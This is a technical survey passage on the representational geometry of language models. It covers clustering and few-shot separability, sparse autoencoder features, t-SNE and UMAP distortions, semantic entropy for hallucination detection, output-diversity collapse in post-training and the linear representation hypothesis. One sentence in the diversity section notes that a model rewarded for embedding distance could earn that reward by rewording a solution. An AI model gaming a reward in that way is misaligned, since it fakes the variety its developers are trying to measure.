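A category can be easy to recognise without forming a visible cluster. For example, suppose two categories in 1,000 dimensions are round clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate and centres 10 apart. Two points from the same category are typically 44.7 apart, and two from different categories 45.8. The silhouette score is about 0.02, which means the categories barely cluster by this measure. Yet if we average five examples of each category and assign each new point to the nearer average, we classify about 98% of points correctly.

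In 2022, the neuroscientist Ben Sorscher and colleagues developed a theory of when such learning from a few examples works. Errors are rarer when the centres are farther apart relative to the spread of the clouds, when the spread covers more dimensions, and when less of it lies along the line between the centres. More dimensions help because random deviations then rarely add up in a misleading direction. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) found that the theory closely predicted the errors of four neural networks on visual puzzles.

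Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, applied the theory to concept categories at various layers of Llama-3-8B and confirmed that it also applies to an embedding model from OpenAI. They report that the geometric properties vary across layers in ways unique to language models. Their approach has an advantage over clustering because learning from a few examples is tested on examples the learner has not seen. However, it measures how easily categories that are already known can be separated, so it doesn't show whether the model's vectors would fall into those categories without labels.

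### Sparse autoencoder features at three scales

The vectors in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary provide a different set of points. Each vector, called a feature, ideally stands for one concept, so the dictionary can be studied as a map of concepts. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) analysed published autoencoders, most with about 16,000 features, for two Google models, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b.

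At the smallest scale they looked for parallelograms, as in the example where the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". They computed the differences between all pairs of features and grouped similar differences, but found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined hidden states for word pairs with a known relation, such as Austria and Vienna, or Switzerland and Bern. The lines from country to capital were far from parallel, largely because one direction in the space tracked word length and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other words. The lines became much closer to parallel after they applied linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions in which the relations differ most relative to the variation within each relation.

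This analysis uses the relation labels to choose its directions, so some improvement is guaranteed, and with many dimensions and few word pairs that improvement could be large. A good control would fit the directions on some pairs and test them on others. The study's main text shows the improvement in plots but doesn't report such a test.

At the middle scale, Li and colleagues tested whether features that are active together also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b and recorded which layer-12 features were active in the same block of 256 tokens. They used only this data, not the features' directions, to divide the features into groups they call lobes. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

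They then tested the lobes against the geometry. They grouped the features again by cosine similarity, and the two groupings agreed 954 standard deviations more than they did with shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On the 20% of features held out from training, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. These controls rule out chance and are much better than those in most studies of clusters.

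The agreement is nevertheless small. It is below 0.1 in the plot for the first test, where 1 would mean identical groupings. With 16,000 points, even a weak relation is many standard deviations from chance, so 954 measures how certain the relation is, not how strong.

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues compared the whole set of features with a round cloud of random points. The variance of the features was spread far less evenly over directions and fell roughly as a power law. It fell most steeply in the middle of the model, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12, compared with −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. They also estimated the entropy of the features, a measure of how evenly points fill a space, and subtracted it from that of a bell-shaped cloud with the same variances. The difference was largest in the middle layers, and they describe it as strong clustering. However, any departure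 from a bell shape lowers the entropy, including curves and long tails, so the measure isn't specific to clusters. Li and colleagues leave open whether lobes, parallelograms or something else causes the difference.

### What two-dimensional maps distort

Many claims about clusters come with a coloured map in which the groups look like islands. The usual methods for drawing one are t-SNE and UMAP. For each point, t-SNE turns distances into neighbour weights. The weight of point j for point i is

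exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / (sum of the same expression over all other points)

where d is the distance in the original space and σ is a scale that the method sets separately for each point, so that each has about the same effective number of neighbours. This number, called the perplexity, is chosen by the researcher. The method then moves points around in the plane until their neighbour weights there match the original ones as well as possible.

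The most familiar distortion is that all clusters come out at similar sizes, because σ is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) mapped two groups, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they looked about the same size. The gaps between groups were also unreliable. With a perplexity of 2, t-SNE drew dramatic clusters from 500 random points.

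Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a perfectly clustered map can come from data with almost no separation. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies each expression in the formula by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels between the top and the bottom, so the map stays the same. But if C is large, the clusters in the data almost disappear. For example, if the distance is 1 within clusters and 3 between them, the silhouette is 0.67. Adding 100 to the squared distances makes the distances 10.05 and 10.44, and the silhouette drops to 0.04. Such data exist when there are enough dimensions, because each point can move the same distance along an extra axis of its own. Bergam and colleagues also drew very different maps from sets of 200 points whose squared distances were all equal to within about 1%.

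Researchers disagree about how much this matters, mainly in biology, where the same maps are used to display cells. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) argues that reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts the data so badly that the maps do more harm than good, even in exploration. It shows that a method that forces the data into the shape of an elephant preserves distances between groups about as well as t-SNE and UMAP do. *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) reproduces this result but argues that distances are the wrong test. In the t-SNE and UMAP maps, a cell's neighbours correctly indicated its type more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% for the elephant and for a simple linear projection.

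The reply is convincing if the maps are used as Lause and colleagues recommend, to suggest hypotheses that are then tested in the full space. It also fits the proof, since adding a constant changes all the distances but not the order of each point's neighbours. Both sides agree that the maps distort distances, but *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that researchers often interpret those distances anyway.

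*ScaleMAP* (2026) found a related distortion when it tested UMAP on two groups of different sizes connected by a thin line of points. The map showed the groups at the same size and made the line much shorter. On such a map, someone could easily miss texts that join two fields, such as medicine and law.

The main results on concept clusters mostly avoid these problems. Khatir and colleagues found their groups in the full space, and Li and colleagues found and tested their lobes without t-SNE, which they used only for display. The exception is a claim by Khatir and colleagues that names and places run from Japan to Europe and the United States across their UMAP map. UMAP doesn't reliably preserve the overall layout of the data, so this claim would need a test on the original distances.

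### Word form, frequency and language

A cluster can also be real without representing a concept. Hidden states of the same word tend to be close together, whatever its role in the sentence. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) measured the share of a token's nearest neighbours that were other occurrences of the same word. The share was close to 1 in the early and middle layers. In the last layers it fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the texts with the most varied vocabulary, which is still about a thousand times the share expected by chance. Clustering the hidden states of single tokens will therefore mostly group them by word, unless the analysis excludes neighbours that are the same word.

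Khatir and colleagues observed something similar in the input table, where the smallest groups followed word form. T5 has separate tokens for the capitalised and uncapitalised versions of many words, and 80% of these tokens shared a group with their counterpart even at the finest setting. They interpret this as grouping by meaning regardless of capitals, which is reasonable because the model receives token numbers rather than letters, so the two versions end up close only if they occur in similar contexts. But this overlap also means that a large share of the sensible-looking groups may consist of variants of one word.

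Frequency also affects the clusters. English names formed their own groups at a broad level, while rarer names from other countries were mixed with place names. Khatir and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of English names in the vocabulary. The language of the training text is a less likely explanation for the groups in ALBERT and T5. Both models learned from English text, so their groups of German or Japanese names can't simply reflect text in those languages. Language is a more plausible explanation for the groups in Llama-3, whose training text was more diverse.

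Held-out labels that cut across all three explanations control for them. For example, if texts about medicine in English and French are closer to each other than to legal texts in their own language, neither shared words nor language can explain the grouping. To control for frequency, a researcher can shuffle labels only among words that are about equally common. Khatir and colleagues used external labels but did not match them in this way. Li and colleagues removed the effect of word length from their parallelograms but did not test whether the lobe for code and mathematics reflects anything beyond the distinctive symbols in those texts.

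### The number of clusters and the layer

The number of clusters is often a matter of judgement. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) used 1,000 clusters per layer to avoid both very large clusters and many tiny ones. In T5's input table, Khatir and colleagues found one group when they used 100 neighbours per token and 9,407 groups when they used 6. No single number is correct, because "names", "French names" and "French surnames" can all be real groups at once. Researchers can test whether a particular group keeps its members when these settings change slightly.

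Li and colleagues varied the number of lobes and tried five measures of how often features are active together, all of which produced the lobe for code and mathematics. Khatir and colleagues report several settings and compare different models, which is a demanding test of stability. For tokens that Llama-3 and T5 share, the 3-billion-parameter versions had 66% of their three nearest neighbours in common, where chance would give almost none. Broader neighbourhoods were less stable, with the 3-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama-3 sharing 56% of the three nearest neighbours but only 27% of the 50 nearest. Small groups of close relatives are therefore better established than large categories. Khatir and colleagues do not report testing their procedure on permuted vectors, which matters because the Louvain method, like k-means, finds groups in random data too.

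The choice of layer can change which clusters exist at all. Doimo and colleagues grouped hidden states by looking for peaks in the density of points, which requires neither a preset number of clusters nor a round shape. When the prompt included worked examples, the early layers of the models grouped exam questions by subject, with related subjects closer together. Late layers grouped them by the letter of the answer. *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026) found that answer clusters can appear very suddenly. In five models, hidden states for multiple-choice questions had silhouettes between −0.02 and 0.04 at one layer, measured in all dimensions, and much higher ones at the next. (Clusters of whole answers to one question are a separate matter.)

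Some of these patterns do not seem to depend much on size. *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering* (2024) trained models to follow instructions and applied k-means to their hidden states. The clusters matched the tasks better in higher layers and became clearer during training. These trends were similar whether each hidden state had 32 coordinates or 2,048. Because the results vary by layer, researchers should report every layer rather than just name the one they used, since a single well-chosen layer could make almost any pattern look typical.

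### Autoencoders that find different features

The points Li and colleagues study come from training an autoencoder, and a second training run can produce different ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on one part of Llama-3-8B, only 30% of the features appeared in all the runs they compared. They conclude that a dictionary of features is a useful way to break up the space, but not a list of the concepts the model truly uses.

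Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) make the result less worrying in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing the hidden states and preserving the model's predictions, while the unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare details of wording. Different runs still found the same small subspace for the unstable features but divided it into features differently, much as two people can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper.

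Groups of features need their own control, because random features can also look organised. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity formed a triangle or a similar simple shape, and selected 13 groups for closer study. It also put random groups of the same sizes through the same screening, and three passed. The real groups did better, but the three false positives make passing the screen weak evidence for any single group.

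No one has run the equivalent test of whether Li and colleagues' lobes depend on training choices. As controls, Li and colleagues shuffled labels and replaced directions within one published autoencoder, but they did not compare it with a second one trained from different starting weights. The lobe for code and mathematics will probably reappear after retraining, since it covers a large part of the dictionary and Gerasimov and colleagues found that subspaces reappear even when individual features don't. Parallelograms are less likely to reappear, because each depends on four particular points, and a new training run may not produce all four.

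## A model's responses as clusters of points

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. If we sample ten or fifty answers and compute an embedding for each, we get a cloud of points. A tight cloud suggests that the answers have much the same content, while separate groups suggest that the model switches between answers with different content. The embeddings normally come from another model that takes only the finished text as input, so the cloud describes what the language model writes but not how it produces it.

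Researchers use these clouds to measure uncertainty and diversity. If the answers to a factual question are spread out, the model's uncertainty is probably high. For a story or a metaphor, spread is desirable, and a tight cloud may mean that the responses all repeat one idea. Both uses depend on deciding which answers count as the same.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known measure of uncertainty comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect confabulations, which they define as claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one.

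Comparing the wording of the answers would overstate the uncertainty, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different. Farquhar and colleagues therefore group the answers by meaning:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Take the answers one at a time. If an answer and the first member of an existing group each imply the other, given the question, add it to that group. Otherwise start a new group.
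3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute their entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c. A simpler "discrete" version uses the share of answers in each group instead, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities, and it performed about as well. GPT-3.5 was prompted to test whether one answer implies another, and its outputs agreed well with the judgements of human raters.

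Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia ten times. It answers Canberra six times, in various wordings, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the discrete semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all differed in meaning.

Mistakes in the grouping can change the entropy a lot. If the procedure wrongly splits the six Canberra answers into two groups of three, the entropy rises to 1.31. If it merges Canberra with Sydney, the entropy falls to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case of wrong splitting. They asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and two sampled answers gave the exact date while a third gave only the year. The method put these answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer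 as a confabulation.

### Grouping by distance instead of entailment

Testing pairs of answers for entailment requires many calls to a second model, so several later methods group the answers by the distance between their embeddings. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.75 and still calls the result semantic entropy, although the two measures can disagree. For example, a cosine threshold may well merge the two earlier sentences about whether a drug is safe for children, which a good entailment test separates. Merging them would hide the model's uncertainty in a case where it matters.

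*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) uses k-medoids, a relative of k-means in which each centre is one of the actual answers. A person can read the central answer of each group, which is harder with an entailment model's verdicts. The method embeds each answer together with its question and chooses the number of groups by how compact and well separated they are. The paper reports competitive results on five question sets and four models, with limited loss compared with entailment.

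Their method has two weaknesses that semantic entropy does not. It needs questions with known answers, because it sets its thresholds to the values that best detect wrong answers. It also returns a single group only if all the embeddings are practically identical. Ten different wordings of one correct answer would fall into two or more groups, and their entropy would be at least 0.33 if the answers were weighted equally. This matters less for one-word answers, which are often identical after the method removes capitals and articles.

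Other methods don't assign each answer to exactly one group. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) lets an answer belong partly to several groups. *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) draws a boundary around all the embeddings and measures uncertainty by the logarithm of the enclosed volume. This avoids choosing a number of groups, though a single stray answer could enlarge the volume considerably.

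Some successors change the sampling or the probabilities. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) also rephrases the question, to find answers that depend on its wording. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that small changes to a model can greatly change the probabilities of its answers, and adjusts for this. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy from the answering model's hidden states, which connects the spread of the model's answers to its internal geometry.

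### How well semantic entropy detects errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method, semantic entropy, on five sets of questions and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' final hidden states.

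Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies can differ simply by mentioning different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split them into 150 claims, and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled new answers to these questions and measured the entropy for each claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

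Some later results are much weaker. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.5951 for entailment-based entropy alone, even though this was the strongest of the many signals it combines. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. It used five samples per question at a lower temperature (which makes likely tokens even more likely), and this probably made the entropy less informative. The probes also learned from labelled examples. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a similar classifier on hidden states did worse when it was trained and tested on different datasets.

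Still, TruthfulQA reveals a limitation that more samples can't remove. If a model answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is 0 and its answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly say that their method can't detect such systematic errors. Sampling settings also affect how often this happens. In *HACK* (2025), Mistral models produced even more false answers with high certainty at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, as we would expect if lower temperatures make samples agree more often.

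The model's confidence in its own tokens might catch some of these errors. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a model can give the same wrong answer every time and still assign a low probability to its wording. But token confidence can also fail where semantic entropy works. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. (A token that certain should come out the same nearly every time, so the samples presumably used different settings.)

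Another remedy is to ask several models. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that a single model often wrote several programs that agreed with each other but were all wrong. Different models usually didn't share these errors, so combining their answers exposed disagreement that didn't appear within any one model's answers. This works only if the models fail in different ways.

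### The "Artificial Hivemind"

There is some evidence that different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations and used 100 of them for their main experiment. They sampled 50 answers to each query from each of 25 models, embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and compared them by cosine similarity. NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, gave the study a best paper award.

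Answers from the same model to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each query and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8; it would be 1 if the models had completely separate styles of answer.

Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". On a two-dimensional map, the answers appeared to form two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The researchers worry that people who rely on models that give such similar answers will come to think more alike.

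In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these similarities look high mainly because of the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarities between answers to different prompts, which have a median of about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to one prompt have the same topic and language, and usually a similar length and tone. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when they used a language model to determine which ideas were different, and 0.72 when they used a clustering algorithm.

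Answers that express different ideas can still have similar embeddings. Suppose that 70% of each embedding's squared length comes from a part that all answers to the prompt share, and 30% from the idea. Even if two ideas are at right angles, the answers have a cosine of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. This is the same shared-offset problem, but within the answers to one prompt. Subtracting the average embedding would remove the shared part, but if most answers compare time to a river, it would also remove some of what represents that comparison.

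The better baseline doesn't explain all of the similarity. Even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% or 32% of pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas. The answers do converge, but by much less than comparing 0.8 with 0.11 suggests. The count of 8 models indicates only partial overlap, because 50 answers would come from about 22 models if the models' answers were fully mixed.

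### Few clusters, few ideas?

The time metaphors are a good test of whether clusters correspond to ideas, because readers can check what each answer compares time to. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained 2,150 of the original team's answers and grouped their embeddings in many dimensions. The answers came from 43 models, a different set from the 25 used for the map. One method found 42 clusters, or 44 when it used more dimensions. HDBSCAN, the density-based method described earlier, found 5. Schaeffer and colleagues then had a language model label the comparisons from the text alone. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%.

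The same answers therefore formed 5 clusters with one algorithm and 42 with another, although nine in ten contained the same image. Answers dominated by one idea can form many clusters, since clusters may reflect length or phrasing. Different ideas can also end up close together when they share most of their vocabulary. For example, "Time is a thief that steals our quiet hours" and "Time is a river that carries off our quiet hours" use different images but mostly the same words.

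This is evidence against the two-cluster description, as Schaeffer and colleagues say. But it hardly refutes the worry about homogeneity, because nine in ten answers with the same image is more uniform than two clusters of similar size would be. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated. They also found that "time" was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so it is a poor example of how models answer in general.

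The labels have limits too. Two river metaphors can make different points, for instance that time can't be reversed or that it wears things down. And the labels come from Claude Fable 5, a language model that may categorize responses differently than people would.

### What training does to the spread

Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant through several stages of further training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies this process in the 7-billion-parameter models of the open Olmo 3 family. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured spread as the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between answers. The average distance was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final reasoning model (Think) and 0.11 for the final ordinary assistant (Instruct).

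The two assistants lost diversity at different stages. Think lost 62% of the base model's spread in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Instruct was down by only 38% after that stage and lost another 23% when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the data, since Think's examples came from only two teacher models and Instruct's from a broader range of sources. The comparison is partly confounded because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost diversity. Models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, kept 93% of the base model's spread on average.

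Some of the lost spread had come from incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on short programming tasks. On a test of following precise instructions, 83.4% remained, so most of the drop there came from correct answers becoming more alike.

They also report the Vendi score, which is meant to give the effective number of different answers. It takes the matrix of pairwise similarities, computes the entropy of its rescaled eigenvalues and exponentiates the result. The average fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 out of a possible 16. But the score has the same baseline problem. Sixteen entirely different ideas with pairwise cosines of 0.7 would score only 3.9. The 0.7 comes from a different embedding model, so it is only a rough guide for Olmo 3. The fall from 3.4 to 1.8 is clear, but a score of 1.8 doesn't mean that the model had fewer than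 two ideas.

The measures can diverge widely for stories. For the Think model, the average distance between story embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. An entailment classifier still found more contradiction than agreement between the stories. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narratives remain logically distinct even though their embeddings converge. This may overstate how different the stories are, because two stories with the same plot contradict each other if their heroes have different names. Some of the variety lost in training may also have been poor writing, since the trained models' stories won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's.

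Rewording the prompt, which requires no retraining, clearly spreads out the embeddings, but it may or may not produce more ideas. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use aren't enough to get the variety back, but the change they tested was switching off the Think model's chain of thought. Schaeffer and colleagues instead changed the prompt, asking 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. This raised the effective number of dimensions that the pooled answers filled from 43.7 to 120.2. The share of the most common idea fell from 0.48 to about 0.35 among answers that the labelling model could classify, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant.

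Some developers now reward models for diversity during training. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) describes methods that add a reward for the embedding distance between solutions to the same mathematics problem. A model could earn that reward by rewording one solution instead of finding a different one.

### Where human judgements agree

Although there are many diversity studies, evidence from human raters is limited. In a 2021 experiment cited by Schaeffer and colleagues, Tevet and Berant compared automatic measures with human ratings of variety in sets of texts. Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings was the best automatic measure of variety in content, but it was worse than human raters. All the measures based on neural networks did worse on texts constructed so that variety in wording gave no clue to variety in content, which shows that part of their apparent sensitivity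 to content was sensitivity to wording.

A classifier trained to decide whether two answers are really different may work better. NoveltyBench, which Schaeffer and colleagues also cite, trained one that reached an AUROC of 0.81 against human labels. Judged by this classifier, a system prompt asking for novelty helped only slightly, which fits the small change in the number of ideas above.

Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human annotations, which record how good people found the answers and which they preferred. These annotations don't test the similarity scores, because they don't record whether two answers expressed the same idea. The study also didn't measure how varied people's own answers to the same prompts would be. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so many human writers might use that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but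 didn't use the crowdworkers' answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

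## Concepts as directions

Grouping "king" and "queen" in one cluster captures what the words share but not how they differ. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* that the differences also follow a pattern. When they subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and added the vector for "woman", the result was very close to the vector for "queen". They concluded that each relation has its own offset, so the four words roughly form a parallelogram. If about the same offset separates most pairs of male and female words, gender is a direction in the space, and two words can differ along it while staying in the same cluster.

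### Analogy tests and their scoring

Researchers turned the parallelogram into a test. Given "a is to b as c is to what?", a program computes b − a + c and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Scores vary a lot with the questions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe word vectors scored 75% on one test but less than 30% on a larger one, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS).

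The usual scoring also makes the test easier, because it excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. If "man" is at (2, 0), "woman" at (2, 1), "king" at (10, 0) and "queen" at (10, 3), then king − man + woman is (10, 1), which is 1 away from "king" and 2 away from "queen". Cosine similarity also ranks "king" above "queen", so "queen" is the answer only because the scoring excludes "king". When the offset is short compared with the distances between words, the test mostly measures whether "queen" is a close neighbour of "king". A fair baseline would ignore the offset and return the nearest neighbour of "king".

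In this example, the steps (0, 1) and (0, 3) point the same way but have different lengths. Later versions of the idea keep the shared direction and drop the requirement of equal length.

### Strong, weak and causal versions

The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea from word pairs to everything a network represents. Its popular form, from 2022, is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

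The claim that features are directions has a strong and a weak version. A single counterexample would refute the strong version, that all features a network uses are directions. There are several good candidates, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, as Lee and colleagues point out, because its defenders can always reply that a failed feature wasn't one of the "some".

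Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims that researchers had made under the same name. For gender, these are:

- **Shared subspace:** the differences between "queen" and "king", "woman" and "man" and all similar pairs lie along one line.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can predict from the model's vector for a text whether the next word will be male or female.
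- **Intervention:** adding a suitable vector changes the gender of the next word and leaves other concepts, such as its language, alone.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a probe may separate two classes perfectly even though no consistent direction leads from one to the other. For example, if each pair of texts has one from each class, one pair could be at (0, 0) and (1, 5) and another at (0, 3) and (1, −4). The first coordinate separates the classes without error, but the step from the first class to the second is (1, 5) in one pair and (1, −7) in the other, which are nearly opposite directions.

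### How the causal inner product unifies the three claims

Park and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the three claims describe the same direction. In their setup, λ is the model's final hidden state for a text, γ(y) is the row for word y in the unembedding matrix, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)).

A concept, in their sense, is something one can vary in isolation. Two concepts are causally separable if all combinations of their values exist. Gender and English/French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The argument then goes as follows:

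1. Assume the subspace claim for a concept W, here gender. The difference γ(queen) − γ(king), and the difference for every similar pair, is a positive multiple of one vector, γ_W.
2. Divide the probability of "queen" by the probability of "king". The softmax denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). This is a positive multiple of λ · γ_W, so γ_W works as a linear probe. That is the measurement claim.
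3. Now add a vector v to λ. The log ratio for gender changes by a multiple of v · γ_W, and the log ratio for a separable concept Z changes by a multiple of v · γ_Z. A clean steering vector therefore needs v · γ_W > 0 and v · γ_Z = 0 for every separable Z. Call this vector λ_W.
4. Replace the ordinary dot product of two concept directions u and v with uᵀMv, where the matrix M makes every pair of separable concepts orthogonal, meaning that the product is zero. This is a causal inner product. The vector Mγ_W then meets both conditions in step 3. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, only one direction meets them, so Mγ_W must point along λ_W.

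The probe and the steering vector are therefore two forms of one direction, and M converts the first into the second. The conversion is necessary because adding the probe itself to the hidden state can also change the scores of other concepts. Suppose the probe γ is (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for French. Adding (1, 0) raises both scores by 1, so steering from "king" towards "queen" also steers towards "reine". The matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) makes the two concepts orthogonal and turns (1, 0) into (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) raises the gender score by 1 and leaves the French score unchanged.

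No one can list the thousands of separable concepts that would determine M, so Park and colleagues assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept gives no information about the value of a separable one. This assumption narrows the choice of M but leaves one free number per dimension. They set M to the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors and acknowledge that they have no principled reason to prefer this choice. This rescales the space so that the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction, an operation known as whitening.

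The proof covers only the last layer because step 2 relies on the softmax formula. A single multiplication turns the final hidden state into word scores, so the log ratio is a weighted sum of that state's coordinates. A hidden state from layer 10 still passes through many non-linear steps, so the log ratio is generally not a weighted sum of its coordinates. Park and colleagues say they don't address intermediate layers.

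This makes it harder to cite the proof in support of probes and steering, since both usually work best in the middle of a model. Lee and colleagues mention a model with 28 layers in which both worked best at layer 15 for traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness, while several of the known non-linear cases come from last layers. They consider the mismatch an open problem. They also argue that the three claims can be unified at any layer, since adding αv to a hidden state raises its score on the probe v by α times the squared length of v. But this holds for any vector, including a random one, and doesn't show that the model's predictions change to match, which is what Park and colleagues proved for the last layer.

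### Testing 27 concepts in Llama-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-7B with 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs, then checked whether the held-out pair followed it more closely than random word pairs did. It did for 26 concepts. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". The method needs single-token words, so the samples are small, ranging from 4 pairs for possessive pronouns to 63 for plurals.

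The directions also worked as probes. The direction from French to Spanish words separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the gender direction didn't. To test steering, the team used prompts that call for the word "king". After "Long live the", a small push along the gender direction made "Queen" the most likely next word, and with stronger pushes "king" dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the strongest push put "woman" first and "queen" second.

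Adding a vector at the last layer changes the log ratio of the probabilities of "queen" and "king" by the dot product of that vector with γ(queen) − γ(king), regardless of the prompt. One could calculate this change from the unembedding matrix without running the model, so the steering result is less surprising than it looks. The experiment confirms that the matrix has a regular arrangement, but it provides little evidence about how the layers produce a hidden state.

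Critics have mainly attacked the finding that separable concepts are nearly orthogonal. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and Lee and colleagues cite work showing that whitening can produce the same effect without causal separability.

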